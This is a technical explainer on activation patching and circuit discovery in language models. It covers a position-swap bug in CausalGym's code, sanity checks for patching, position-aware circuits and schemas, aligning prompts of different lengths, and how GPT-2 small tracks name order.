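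Arora and colleagues took each method's score at its best position in the sentence for every layer, then averaged these scores over the layers. DAS scored highest, followed by probes and then the difference of means. PCA and k-means scored considerably lower, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses labels, scored only slightly higher than a random direction. They also scored whole-state patching, which copies all of $h_s$, as a baseline.

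### Which words the code reads

CausalGym divides each sentence into regions, such as the subject or the verb. Matching regions "may have an unequal number of tokens", according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, so Arora and colleagues meant to copy from the last token of a region in one sentence to the last token of the same region in the other.

Take "The taxi drivers that hated the manager" as the receiving sentence and "The guard that hated the manager" as the source. If every word is one token, they have seven and six tokens:

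| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving sentence | The | taxi | drivers | that | hated | the | manager |
| Source sentence | The | guard | that | hated | the | manager | pad |

The subject ends at column 2 in the receiving sentence and at column 1 in the source. Swapping the two numbers gives this result:

| Call | Receiving sentence | Source sentence |
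|---|---|---|
| Correct | column 2, "drivers" | column 1, "guard" |
| As released | column 1, "taxi" | column 2, "that" |

Tanyel and Ayvaz used CausalGym's sampler to draw a pair for which the released call reads these same two words, "taxi" and "that". The state at "taxi" can't encode that the subject is plural, because the causal mask hides "drivers" from it.

When the source sentence is longer, the call can run past the end of the receiving sentence. If we exchange the two sentences above and patch the final word, "manager", that word is at column 5 in the receiving sentence and column 6 in the source. The released call therefore reads "the" in the source and the pad in the receiving sentence. In a second pair from the sampler, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the call read "down" and the padding. Changing a pad after the last word does not affect the answer, because no earlier token can attend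 to it.

The swap also affects how some methods choose their direction. Difference of means, for example, uses states that the same code collects from the receiving sentences. CausalGym's training set contains every pair in both orders, so each sentence is the receiving one once. For the pair above, the code collects the state at "taxi" for the plural class and the state at "that" for the singular class. The resulting direction would partly separate those two words instead of separating plural from singular.

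### Why ten tasks are unaffected

The swap matters only when the two position numbers differ. They are equal whenever both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the region, even if their total lengths differ. In the example, patching "The" is safe because it is at column 0 in both sentences.

In the ten unaffected tasks, the paired sentences have the same number of tokens in every region. Four of these tasks test words such as "any" that need a negative context, and their sentences differ only in whether they begin with "No" or "The". In the other six, the only change is from "that" to "what" or "who", as in "I know that the uncle grabbed" and "I know what the uncle grabbed".

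In the other 19 tasks, the numbers differ for 12% to 100% of the training pairs, depending on the task. Eight of these tasks add a word or a comma to one sentence, as in "While the lawyers lost the plans" and "The lawyers lost the plans". The other 11 replace words with others that can have a different token count. The six number-agreement tasks change the noun as well as its grammatical number, so a pair may contrast "senators" with "minister". Two unrelated nouns are less likely to have equal token counts than two forms of one noun.

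### What changed in the rerun

The published scores already show a difference between the two groups of tasks. These are CausalGym's scores for the Pythia model with 31 million parameters on two unaffected tasks and two affected ones:

| Task | Swap matters | Whole state | Probe | Difference of means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that" or "what" before a missing object | no | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 2.19 |
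| "No" or "The" before "any" | no | 2.09 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 1.05 |
| "himself" or "themselves" after a prepositional phrase | yes | 3.85 | 3.44 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| "While the" or "The" before a prepositional phrase | yes | 3.24 | 2.07 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

Across the nine published model sizes, the median score of the difference of means was 0.96 to 1.00 times that of whole-state patching on the ten unaffected tasks, but 0.54 to 0.71 times on the other 19. This doesn't prove that the swap caused the gap, because the ten tasks all test two kinds of grammar, which might suit the difference of means better.

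To separate these explanations, Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the original code on the five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, once as released and once with the positions in the right order. They tested the 19 affected tasks, plus two unaffected tasks as controls. On the controls, every deterministic method gave identical scores in both runs. At the three larger sizes, the released code reproduced the published scores to two decimals on all 19 affected tasks, except for some LDA scores. They could not make this comparison at the two smallest sizes because the weights at the published address had changed.

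With the positions corrected, the median for the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of whole-state patching to 0.96–0.98. Linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. They had less room to improve because their median on the 19 tasks, calculated from CausalGym's published scores for the 31-million-parameter model, was already 0.94, although they reached only 0.64 on the "While the" task in the table. PCA and k-means stayed at 0.12–0.36.

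The error therefore explains why the difference of means, and to a lesser extent probes, fell short of whole-state patching on these tasks. It probably also explains most of the published gap between the difference of means and probes. Their corrected ranges overlap, and on the ten unaffected tasks their published scores for the 31-million-parameter model differed by at most 0.06.

Something other than the swap explains the low ranking of PCA and k-means on most tasks. On the ten tasks the swap didn't affect, PCA still reached only 0.39 to 0.69 of the whole-state score at 31 million parameters. One likely reason is that PCA ignores the labels. If the subjects are many different nouns, the direction of greatest variation may reflect which noun is used rather than whether it is plural. LDA scored at most 0.10 on those ten tasks, so the swap can't explain its low scores there either.

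After retraining with the corrected positions, DAS still beat every other method on all 19 tasks at all five sizes. Its median was 1.9 to 3.7 times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this difference largely to DAS's training objective.

### Testing the code by patching a whole layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz also describe a check that can expose mistakes in patching code. The experimenter copies the state at every position of one layer from the source run into the receiving run. If the two prompts have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding, the patched run must reproduce the total effect exactly.

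Write $z$ for the logit difference, so that the total effect is $T = z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{receiving}}$. Suppose the experimenter copies every state after layer 5. Layer 6 then starts from the same states as in the source run, with the same weights, position IDs and attention mask, so its output is also the same. The same argument applies to layer 7 and every later layer, and the model ends with $z_{\text{patched}} = z_{\text{source}}$. The effect of the patch is therefore

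$$z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{receiving}} = z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{receiving}} = T$$

The score is exactly 1 on the normalised scale used earlier. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut, because every path from the input to the answer passes through it. The result holds at any layer if each layer's only input is the output of the one before it. Their software library, OwnEffect, includes the check and supports GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma-2.

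The identity holds whatever the model has learned, so a failure points to a problem in the experiment. The code may write states to the wrong columns, or save them after layer 5 and insert them after layer 6. The two runs may use different masks, or position IDs with different gaps between words. Rounding can also change the score slightly, but it would not usually explain a score of 0.8.

A pass doesn't show that matching columns contain matching words. If we keep the earlier source prompt, "Today Zelda lives in Paris and speaks", and lengthen the receiving prompt to "Today Anna lives in Rome and now speaks", both have eight tokens, so copying a whole layer gives a score of 1. But "Paris" is at column 5 and "Rome" is at column 4, so patching column 4 alone would still copy the state at "in" into the position of "Rome".

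The check can also miss an offset. If a GPT-2 source run has an offset, the copied states include its effect, so a whole-layer patch reproduces that run's answer. The total effect measured from the same run also includes the offset, so the score is still 1.

### Why one position gives no such guarantee

Most patching maps change one position at a time. The later layers then combine one state from the source run with many from the receiving run, a mixture that neither prompt produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this a partial cut.

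One example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and a film review in which two words carry the sentiment: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The paired review replaces both words with negative ones. At layer 2, patching either word alone moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The other word still comes from the receiving run, so a score of 0.5 is correct here and doesn't indicate a bug.

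A partial cut can also score above 100%. In Pythia-410m, on the same kind of review, patching both sentiment words gave 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The same patch did not exceed 100% in any of the other six models tested. Before the first layer, patching those two words gives exactly 100%, because the two inputs differ nowhere else. Later layers spread the information to other tokens, so patching the two words there is no longer guaranteed to give exactly 100%.

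The final token's state after the last layer is an exception among single positions. Only normalisation and the conversion to logits follow, and both use only that state, so copying it must give exactly $T$, even if the prompts have different lengths.

This makes it a better test for the CausalGym error than the whole-layer check. A whole-layer patch can't reveal the swap on prompts of equal length, because the swapped position numbers are the same, and the whole-layer result doesn't apply to prompts of unequal length. But in the original taxi-driver example, the correct call copies the final state from column 5 of the source to column 6 of the receiving sentence. The swapped call would write to column 5 instead and leave the state at column 6 unchanged, so the score would be 0 instead of the required 1.

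## Prompts of different lengths in circuit discovery

The experiments so far patched one pair of prompts at a time. Circuit discovery combines patching scores from hundreds of pairs, so a researcher has to decide which tokens play the same role in each prompt, even when the prompts differ in length.

A circuit is a part of a model that can perform a task while the rest of the model is ablated, and circuit discovery is the search for the smallest such part. Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and final logits, with a connection from each node to any node that takes its output as input. They score each connection by how much patching it would change the answer, keep the highest-scoring connections, and test whether these alone reproduce the full model's answers.

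Each node has a separate copy at every token. For one-sentence prompts, this gives GPT-2 small almost 600,000 connections and Llama-3-8B about 26 million. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that most automatic methods do not choose between these copies. Instead, these methods add up a connection's scores over all positions, then keep or drop the connection at every position. Researchers who find circuits by hand can tell positions apart by following attention patterns, but this is slow, and strong attention doesn't prove that a token affects the answer.

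### Two errors from adding up scores

Here are invented scores for three connections in a four-token prompt:

| Connection | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum | Sum ignoring signs | Largest ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Connection A has the strongest effect at any single token, but its positive and negative scores almost cancel, so summing them ranks it last. Summing absolute values instead fixes A's ranking but still puts B above C, even though B has little effect at any one token. Haklay and colleagues call the first problem cancellation and the second overestimation.

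To see how often this happens, they scored the connections of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which the model has to complete sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk. They then compared the top of the ranking under different ways of adding up. For cancellation, they compared sums that keep the signs within each prompt with sums that ignore them. For overestimation, they compared sums that ignore signs with the largest score at any one token. As a control, they used the same rule on three different subsets of the data:

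| Connections kept | Lists differ through cancellation | Control | Lists differ through overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Changing the rule therefore alters the list four to seven times as much as changing the data. We can't tell from these figures which list is better, since that depends on how well the resulting circuits work.

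*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured cancellation differently. In five models, on prompts with a repeated prefix, adding positive and negative scores across positions cancelled 7–13% of their total size. The scores were exactly zero at the 17 tokens before the repeated prefix because the receiving and source prompts were identical up to that point, so patching those tokens changed nothing.

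### Scoring connections within and between tokens

Patching millions of connections one by one would take too long, so Haklay and colleagues build on edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient. Let $M$ be the score of the answer, such as a logit difference. For a connection from node $u$ to node $v$ at the same token, the estimate is

$$g \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

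Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the receiving prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the source prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. If the output of $u$ changes by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (3, 4), the estimated effect is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. One run on each prompt and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect of every connection within a token. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when the two outputs are far apart.

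This formula cannot score a connection between different tokens, because that information passes through attention. Haklay and colleagues therefore add three connections for every pair of tokens that a head can link, one each for the value, key and query. If $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$, the head's output at $t$ is

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output map. They work out what this output would be after replacing one vector, then multiply the change by the gradient at the head's output.

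Replacing the value at an earlier token $t'$ does not change the attention weights, so the output changes by $a_{tt'} W_O (v_{t'}^* - v_{t'})$, which is zero if $t'$ receives no attention.

Replacing a key changes one attention score, but it changes all the weights because they must add up to one. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. If a new key raises the first token's score by $\ln 3$, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, so the second token loses half its weight even though its own key is the same.

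For the query connection, the new query enters only the score between $t$ and $t'$, while the old query still determines the other scores. This mixture gives each pair of tokens its own score, but a real head uses one query for all of its scores, so the model would not reach this state on either prompt.

The program uses these scores to build the circuit backwards from the logits at the last token. At each step, it adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. It stops at a chosen size, then removes any node with no path from the input.

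Haklay and colleagues first tried this on the Greater-Than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 41. The source prompt has "01" in place of "41", so it no longer rules out low numbers. The new circuits matched the full model about as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, because a circuit that ignores position must include every copy of a connection, and a 12-token prompt has 12 copies of each connection within a token. But the result also shows that most of those copies are unnecessary for the task.

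### Schemas

Every Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens with the same roles, so the scores at each position can be averaged over the dataset. Averaging by position fails if one prompt is about a "war" and another about the "Black Plague", because the subjects differ in length and the tokens after them no longer line up. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. Both "war" and "Black Plague" belong to the span Subject, which is treated as one position whatever its length.

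The program still calculates scores token by token in each prompt. It then adds up the scores of all connections that run between the same two spans, and averages over the $N$ prompts in the dataset:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \sum_{k \in K_n(c)} g_n(k)$$

Here $c$ is a connection between spans, $K_n(c)$ is the set of token-level connections it covers in prompt $n$, and $g_n(k)$ is the score of a connection $k$ in that set. In an invented example, a value connection from Subject to the verb "lasted" scores 0.8 in the "war" prompt. In the other prompt, it scores 0.5 from "Black" and −0.3 from "Plague", which add up to 0.2. The schema's score is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5.

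To test the finished circuit on a prompt, the program turns each connection between spans back into all the token-level connections it covers. A circuit that includes the Subject span therefore has more connections in the "Black Plague" prompt than in the "war" prompt, and Haklay and colleagues report its average size across prompts.

### How well the circuits work

The schema experiments covered three tasks, with 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. They used GPT-2 small for Greater-Than, both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B for the indirect-object task, and Llama-3-8B for Winobias, a test of gender bias. Llama could not do Greater-Than because its tokeniser splits a four-digit year into three digits and one, so a prompt ending in "17" splits the year in a way that is unfamiliar to the model.

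In a typical Winobias sentence, a doctor offers a nurse some apples "because she had too many of them". A question about whom "she" refers to then follows. The researchers kept only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotyped answer, here the nurse, because they wanted to find the circuit behind the bias.

Their main measure is hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token. On every task and model, circuits that distinguish positions reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore them. They also measured soft faithfulness, the circuit's answer score $M$ divided by the full model's. On Winobias it dropped sharply for small circuits, because many of these gave the correct answer where the full model gave the biased one. A small circuit can therefore do better than the model at the task while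 being a poor account of the model's behavior. Larger circuits reproduced the bias.

Absolute faithfulness scores should be read with some caution. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that the scores of three published circuits depended heavily on how the experimenter ablated the rest of the model. The published indirect-object circuit was much less faithful under a more precise test. Haklay and colleagues evaluate all their circuits for a task on the same prompts, so their comparison between methods is more reliable than any single score.

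### Writing schemas automatically

Designing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to do it. Claude proposed schemas for three groups of five prompts and merged them into one. If the merged schema failed on 20% or more of the 15 prompts, the process started again. Once a schema passed, Claude divided each prompt in the dataset into the schema's spans.

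In one version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most affected the answer, and had to give any token that was important in many prompts its own span. The mask came from the gradient of $M$ with respect to each token's embedding.

The researchers called a division valid if it had all the spans in the right order and put every token in exactly one span. Between 92.4% and 100% of divisions were valid. A person dividing the prompts by the same schema agreed with 81.5–100% of the span assignments, depending on the task. These figures are from the best of three attempts, but in one attempt only 48.1% of the divisions were valid. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not reach the required level.

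The faithfulness of the resulting circuits is a better test of a schema than agreement on where its spans begin and end, because spans can be agreed on and still not suit the model. Circuits from the schemas with masks were about as faithful as those from schemas designed by people, and slightly better on the indirect-object task in Llama. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema, developed for GPT-2 small, may fit Llama less well.

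In Greater-Than, small circuits were less faithful when Claude defined the spans without the mask. That schema put all four digits of the first year in one span, while the human schema and the schema with the mask separated the first two digits from the last two. The combined span was probably worse because it forces the circuit to include useless connections at "17". The receiving and source prompts are the same up to and including that token, so every score there is zero and only "41" carries the difference. At larger circuit sizes, though, the schema without the mask did better.

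### What remains misaligned

A schema makes roles comparable across prompts but doesn't undo the change in position. The extra token in "Black Plague", like the one in the split name "Zelda", raises the position ID of every later word. It also puts "lasted" three tokens after "The" instead of two.

Suppose a head's connection from "The" to "lasted" scores 0.8 at distance 2 and 0.2 at distance 3. With equal numbers of both prompts, the schema averages these to 0.5, which hides the effect of distance. A researcher can check for this by scoring prompts with one-token and two-token subjects separately. A difference would justify looking further, though it could also come from the subjects themselves rather than from distance.

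Summing within a span brings cancellation back on a smaller scale. In the invented example above, the scores for "Black" and "Plague" partly cancelled, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would have summed to zero, making the subject seem irrelevant. Shorter spans reduce this problem, but then fewer prompts fit the schema.

The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues split the indirect-object prompts into two datasets, depending on which name came first. Putting both names in one span would have allowed a single dataset, but it would have mixed the effects of the two names.

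Pooling can also combine different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for prompts that asked about items at different positions in an entity-binding task, where the model must track which items belong together. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 0.60–0.76 of their connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 0.41. Circuits also worked less well on prompts about more distant positions. Averaging over all the prompts would produce a single circuit, even though the model may use several.

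### Whether a prompt and its counterfactual need equal length

Haklay and colleagues' method requires a prompt and its counterfactual to have the same length, though they don't state this as a rule. The formula subtracts $z_u$ from $z_u^*$ at one token position, so both runs must have a state at that position, and the result is useful only if the two tokens there play the same role.

Their datasets satisfy this condition. Greater-Than replaces one two-digit token with another. In the indirect-object task, the counterfactual keeps the sentence structure and changes the names, which take one token each. Winobias replaces states with an average over 16 examples instead of using a counterfactual prompt. Its professions are single tokens, so swapping them doesn't change a sentence's length.

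If a researcher used "Black Plague" as the counterfactual for "war", the columns would be misaligned, as they were with "Anna" and "Zelda". At column 2, the formula would subtract the state at "lasted" from the state at "Plague". A schema cannot fix this, because it combines scores after the subtraction. With a schema, a dataset can contain both the pair "war" and "flood" and the pair "Black Plague" and "Cold War", but the schema gives no rule for comparing "war" directly with "Black Plague".

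### Other ways to match positions

The simplest alternative is to generate every prompt from one template with a fixed number of tokens. Haklay and colleagues note that earlier automatic methods that kept positions separate had mostly been tested on such data. A template avoids alignment errors but ties each role to one position. If "lasted" is always token 2, a head that attends to the verb and a head that attends to token 2 get the same scores.

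Another option is to match only a few important tokens by hand, so that the number of words between them can vary. For the indirect-object task, researchers had already identified five single-token roles, including the two names and the last word, and these were enough for a faithful circuit across several templates. This method works only if the researcher knows which tokens matter, and the researcher can easily miss a mechanism that uses some other word.

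When two prompts have different lengths but the same continuation, a researcher can count positions from the start of that continuation. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to study how a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning. They gave descriptions of ethical disputes to Gemma-4-E4B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, and asked whether the author of each description was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

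The added sentence moves every token after it to a later column. Im and colleagues therefore ran the model on the same response after each prompt and matched tokens by their position relative to the start of the response. If the response starts at column 200 in the shorter run and column 215 in the longer run, the state at column 220 in the longer run replaces the one at column 205 in the shorter run, because both belong to the sixth token of the response. The researchers could also match the tokens of the question, which comes between the added sentence and the response and has the same wording in both prompts.

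They measured how far a patch moved the next-token probabilities towards those under the other prompt, with 100% meaning a complete match. Patching the question together with "filler" tokens in the response, such as line breaks and punctuation, recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. The different sets of tokens they tried recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as an equal number of random tokens. The states at these tokens therefore carry part of the opinion's influence, but most of it remains unexplained.

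This method aligns the words but not their distances from the rest of the prompt. The user's opinion makes one prompt longer, which puts the response further from the description of the dispute. The copied states may therefore reflect that distance as well as the opinion. Replacing the opinion with a neutral sentence of the same token count, instead of omitting it, would separate the two effects.

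In one part of their work, Im and colleagues also avoided matching states. They trained a small network to edit the states in one run so that the next-token probabilities resembled those from the other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, this recovered 47.8% of the difference, compared with 20.4% when they trained the network to reproduce the other run's states. The training needs only a shared response, so the prompts can have any length. But the network might find edits that work without resembling anything the model normally does, so the researchers used patching to check its results.

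### Tasks in which positions have no fixed role

All these methods assume that the researcher can name the places where the computation happens. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) give a simple task where this is difficult. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8". The model has to predict the last number, which is how many times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar. The strings vary in length from 7 to 31 characters, and the model was right 99.53% of the time.

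In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier copies of "v" and gets the count. In the second layer, the colon copies the count from that "v", and the model produces the answer. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by patching from strings of equal length that differed in one character before the bar. The colon and the "v" after the bar are easy to patch because their roles are clear. But the third character before the bar may count towards the answer in one string and not in another.

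They see two ways to describe such a circuit. A single circuit for all strings would connect every earlier position to one node, which would reveal little about how the model counts. A separate circuit for each string would show which characters matter, but the researcher would have to find thousands of circuits and then explain what determines which one the model uses.

A schema has the same problem. Its natural span is the whole string before the bar, which groups the counted letters with the others. Separate labels for "matching letter" and "other letter" would be useful, but these letters alternate irregularly, and a schema's spans must be unbroken and in a fixed order. Dropping that requirement and grouping tokens by whether they match would assume part of the mechanism that circuit discovery is supposed to find.

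The problem is milder in addition. Huang and colleagues trained another small model to add three-digit numbers without padding the answers to equal length. In $362 + 405 = 767$, the third digit of the answer is the ones digit, while in $824 + 692 = 1516$ it is the tens digit. When the model predicted the third digit, its first layer worked the same way in both cases, but its second layer worked differently. In this task, the researcher can split the data by answer length.

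### Counting in words and characters

The right way to match positions also depends on how the model represents position. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda tested whether GPT-2 small represents a word's place in a sequence separately from token position. He put seven random words after a fixed opening of about 19 tokens. Each word had one to three tokens, so the fourth word could end at many token positions. He trained a linear probe to predict each word's place in the sequence from the state after layer 3 at the word's last token.

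Among tokens at the same position, the probe's predictions still tended towards the correct word number. They were most accurate for the first few words and much less accurate for later ones. Nanda describes the experiment as a few hours' work and lists several weaknesses. Word number and token position were still correlated in his data. The probe may also have used a simpler cue, since a word's last token can begin with a space only if the word is one token long, and a run of short words means a higher word number at a given position. He also did not test whether the model uses this information.

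Models can also track position in units smaller than tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten features, or internal signals, that respond to the number of characters since the start of a line. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two lines with the same number of tokens can have different character counts, so prompts matched by token count may not be aligned for these features.

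For word number, Nanda suggests a patching experiment that keeps the token count equal. A three-token word followed by a one-token word has the same length as words of one, two and one tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | dram | at | isation | apple |
| Three words | help | token | izer | apple |

In both sequences "apple" has the same column and position ID, but it is the second word in one and the third in the other. Copying early states between the two could show where the model computes the word number. The words before "apple" also differ in meaning, so the experimenter would need many such pairs to separate the effect of word number from that of particular words.

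## The order of two names in GPT-2 small

The simplest order a model can track is which of two names comes first. Researchers have studied this most closely in the indirect-object task, which uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. If the opening is changed to "When John and Mary went to the store", the answer is still "Mary", but the repeated name, "John", now comes first in the pair instead of second.

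A model could solve the first prompt by avoiding "John" wherever it occurs, or by avoiding whichever name comes second. Both rules give "Mary", so the answer alone can't show which one the model uses. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) separated the two rules by changing the order of the names and the names themselves independently.

### Crossing name order with name identity

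GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The prompts came from 15 templates, each used in both name orders, and every name was one token long. On 100,000 prompts, the right name had a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and its logit was 3.56 higher on average.

The name mover heads copy a name to the output. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) suppress the name movers' attention to the repeated name. At the last token, these four heads attend mostly to the second "John" and write a signal that the name movers use in their queries. Replacing this signal with one from prompts with three unrelated names increased the name movers' attention to the first "John".

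The signal could contain the repeated name, its earlier position, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues copied the output of all four heads from altered source prompts. The table shows this for the receiving prompt with "Mary and John", with the logit difference taken as "Mary" minus "John". The predictions assume that nothing else in the model tells the two names apart:

| Source prompt | If the signal is only the name | If it is only the position | Measured |
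|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (unchanged) | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Anna and Ben … Ben (new names) | near 0 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … John (order reversed) | 3.55 | about −3.55 | −0.99 |
| Ben and Anna … Ben (both changes) | near 0 | about −3.55 | −1.96 |

The last row is the clearest evidence for a position signal. Its source prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", yet the patch makes the model prefer "John". This makes sense if the heads signal to avoid the name that comes first, which is "Mary" in the receiving prompt.

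The measured values fit neither simple account, so the signal must contain information about both the names and their order. Reversing the order lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original names and by 4.41 with new ones. Replacing the names lowers it by 1.10 in the original order and by 0.97 in the reversed order. Each change has nearly the same effect with or without the other, which a single comparison could not have shown.

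Two further source prompts made "Mary" the repeated name. The measured difference was 1.77 when the repeated name stayed second and −3.16 when it came first. Wang and colleagues summarise all six results with the formula

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. $N$ is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position has more than twice the weight of the name. The average error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference.

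### Order, distance or position ID

Swapping the names changes more than their order. In the example, the first "John" moves from column 3 to column 1, which puts it eight tokens before the second "John" instead of six. The heads could be passing on the first "John"'s position ID, its distance from the second "John" or its rank among the names.

Wang and colleagues tested the position ID by copying the heads' output from sentences with longer openings, which shifted both occurrences of the repeated name by the same amount. The patch changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57, so they expect the signal to depend mostly on the distance between the two occurrences.

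This control doesn't separate distance from order, because the first name is always further back than the second. A source prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the little corner store, John gave a drink to" could separate them, because "John" is still the second name but its two occurrences are now eight tokens apart. Copying the heads' output from this prompt should have much the same effect as reversing the order if the heads pass on distance, and little effect if they pass on order.

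The position signal seems to come from earlier heads at the second "John", which attend to the first "John" or the token after it. Patching these heads from prompts with the position changed lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads did. Patching them from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

This is an early result on a small model. Wang and colleagues did not work out how some of these heads encode position, and a first look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complex behavior. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of such prompts correctly.

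### Searching for a single direction

The repeated name is either first or second, so one direction in the model's state might be enough to represent its position. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for such a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS). They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden state inside that layer's MLP, both at the last token of the prompt. Both places are between the heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it.

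Their test pairs differed only in the order of the names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, which rules out normalising by the total effect. They instead measured how much a patch reduces the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{receiving}}}$$

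A reduction of 0% means no change, and one above 100% means that the model now scores the repeated name above the other one on average. The repeated name is the wrong answer to both prompts, so a patch can't produce this result just by copying the source prompt's answer. For comparison, when Wang and colleagues patched with the order reversed and the names unchanged, the difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, a reduction of 128%.

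Copying along the trained direction in the residual stream gave a reduction of 140.7%. Copying along the direction in the MLP gave 46.7%, which is substantial for one component in a task where several heads normally supply the signal. But copying the MLP's whole hidden state, which includes that direction, gave −8%, which means it slightly strengthened the original answer.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

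A patch along one direction can change the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the state. Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, stores three hidden values and returns $x$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

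The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose the receiving run has $x = 1$ and the source run has $x = 5$, so that their states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5):

| What the patch copies | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
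| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The states differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the last direction. The patch adds this component, (2, 2, 0), to the receiving state. Part of the difference in $h_1$ therefore ends up in $h_2$, where it affects the output. The output is exactly the one expected from copying $x$, but the patch produced it through $h_2$, which is zero in every ordinary run.

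An MLP layer can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands the residual stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then maps them back to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output. The position signal enters the MLP from the residual stream, so it can affect those dimensions even if it doesn't affect the MLP's output. The map back can also write in the direction that the name movers read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find misleading directions in most MLP layers between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it.

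### Telling the two directions apart

Makelov and colleagues applied the same tests to both trained directions. They split each one into a part that later components can read and a part they can't, then copied along each part separately. In the MLP, the unreadable part is what the output map sends to zero. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later head, so there they approximated the unreadable part as the part that doesn't affect the queries of three name movers.

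| Copied at the last token | Reduction, MLP hidden state | Reduction, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Readable part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Unreadable part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the part that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual-stream direction's effect. Copying the whole residual-stream state also works.

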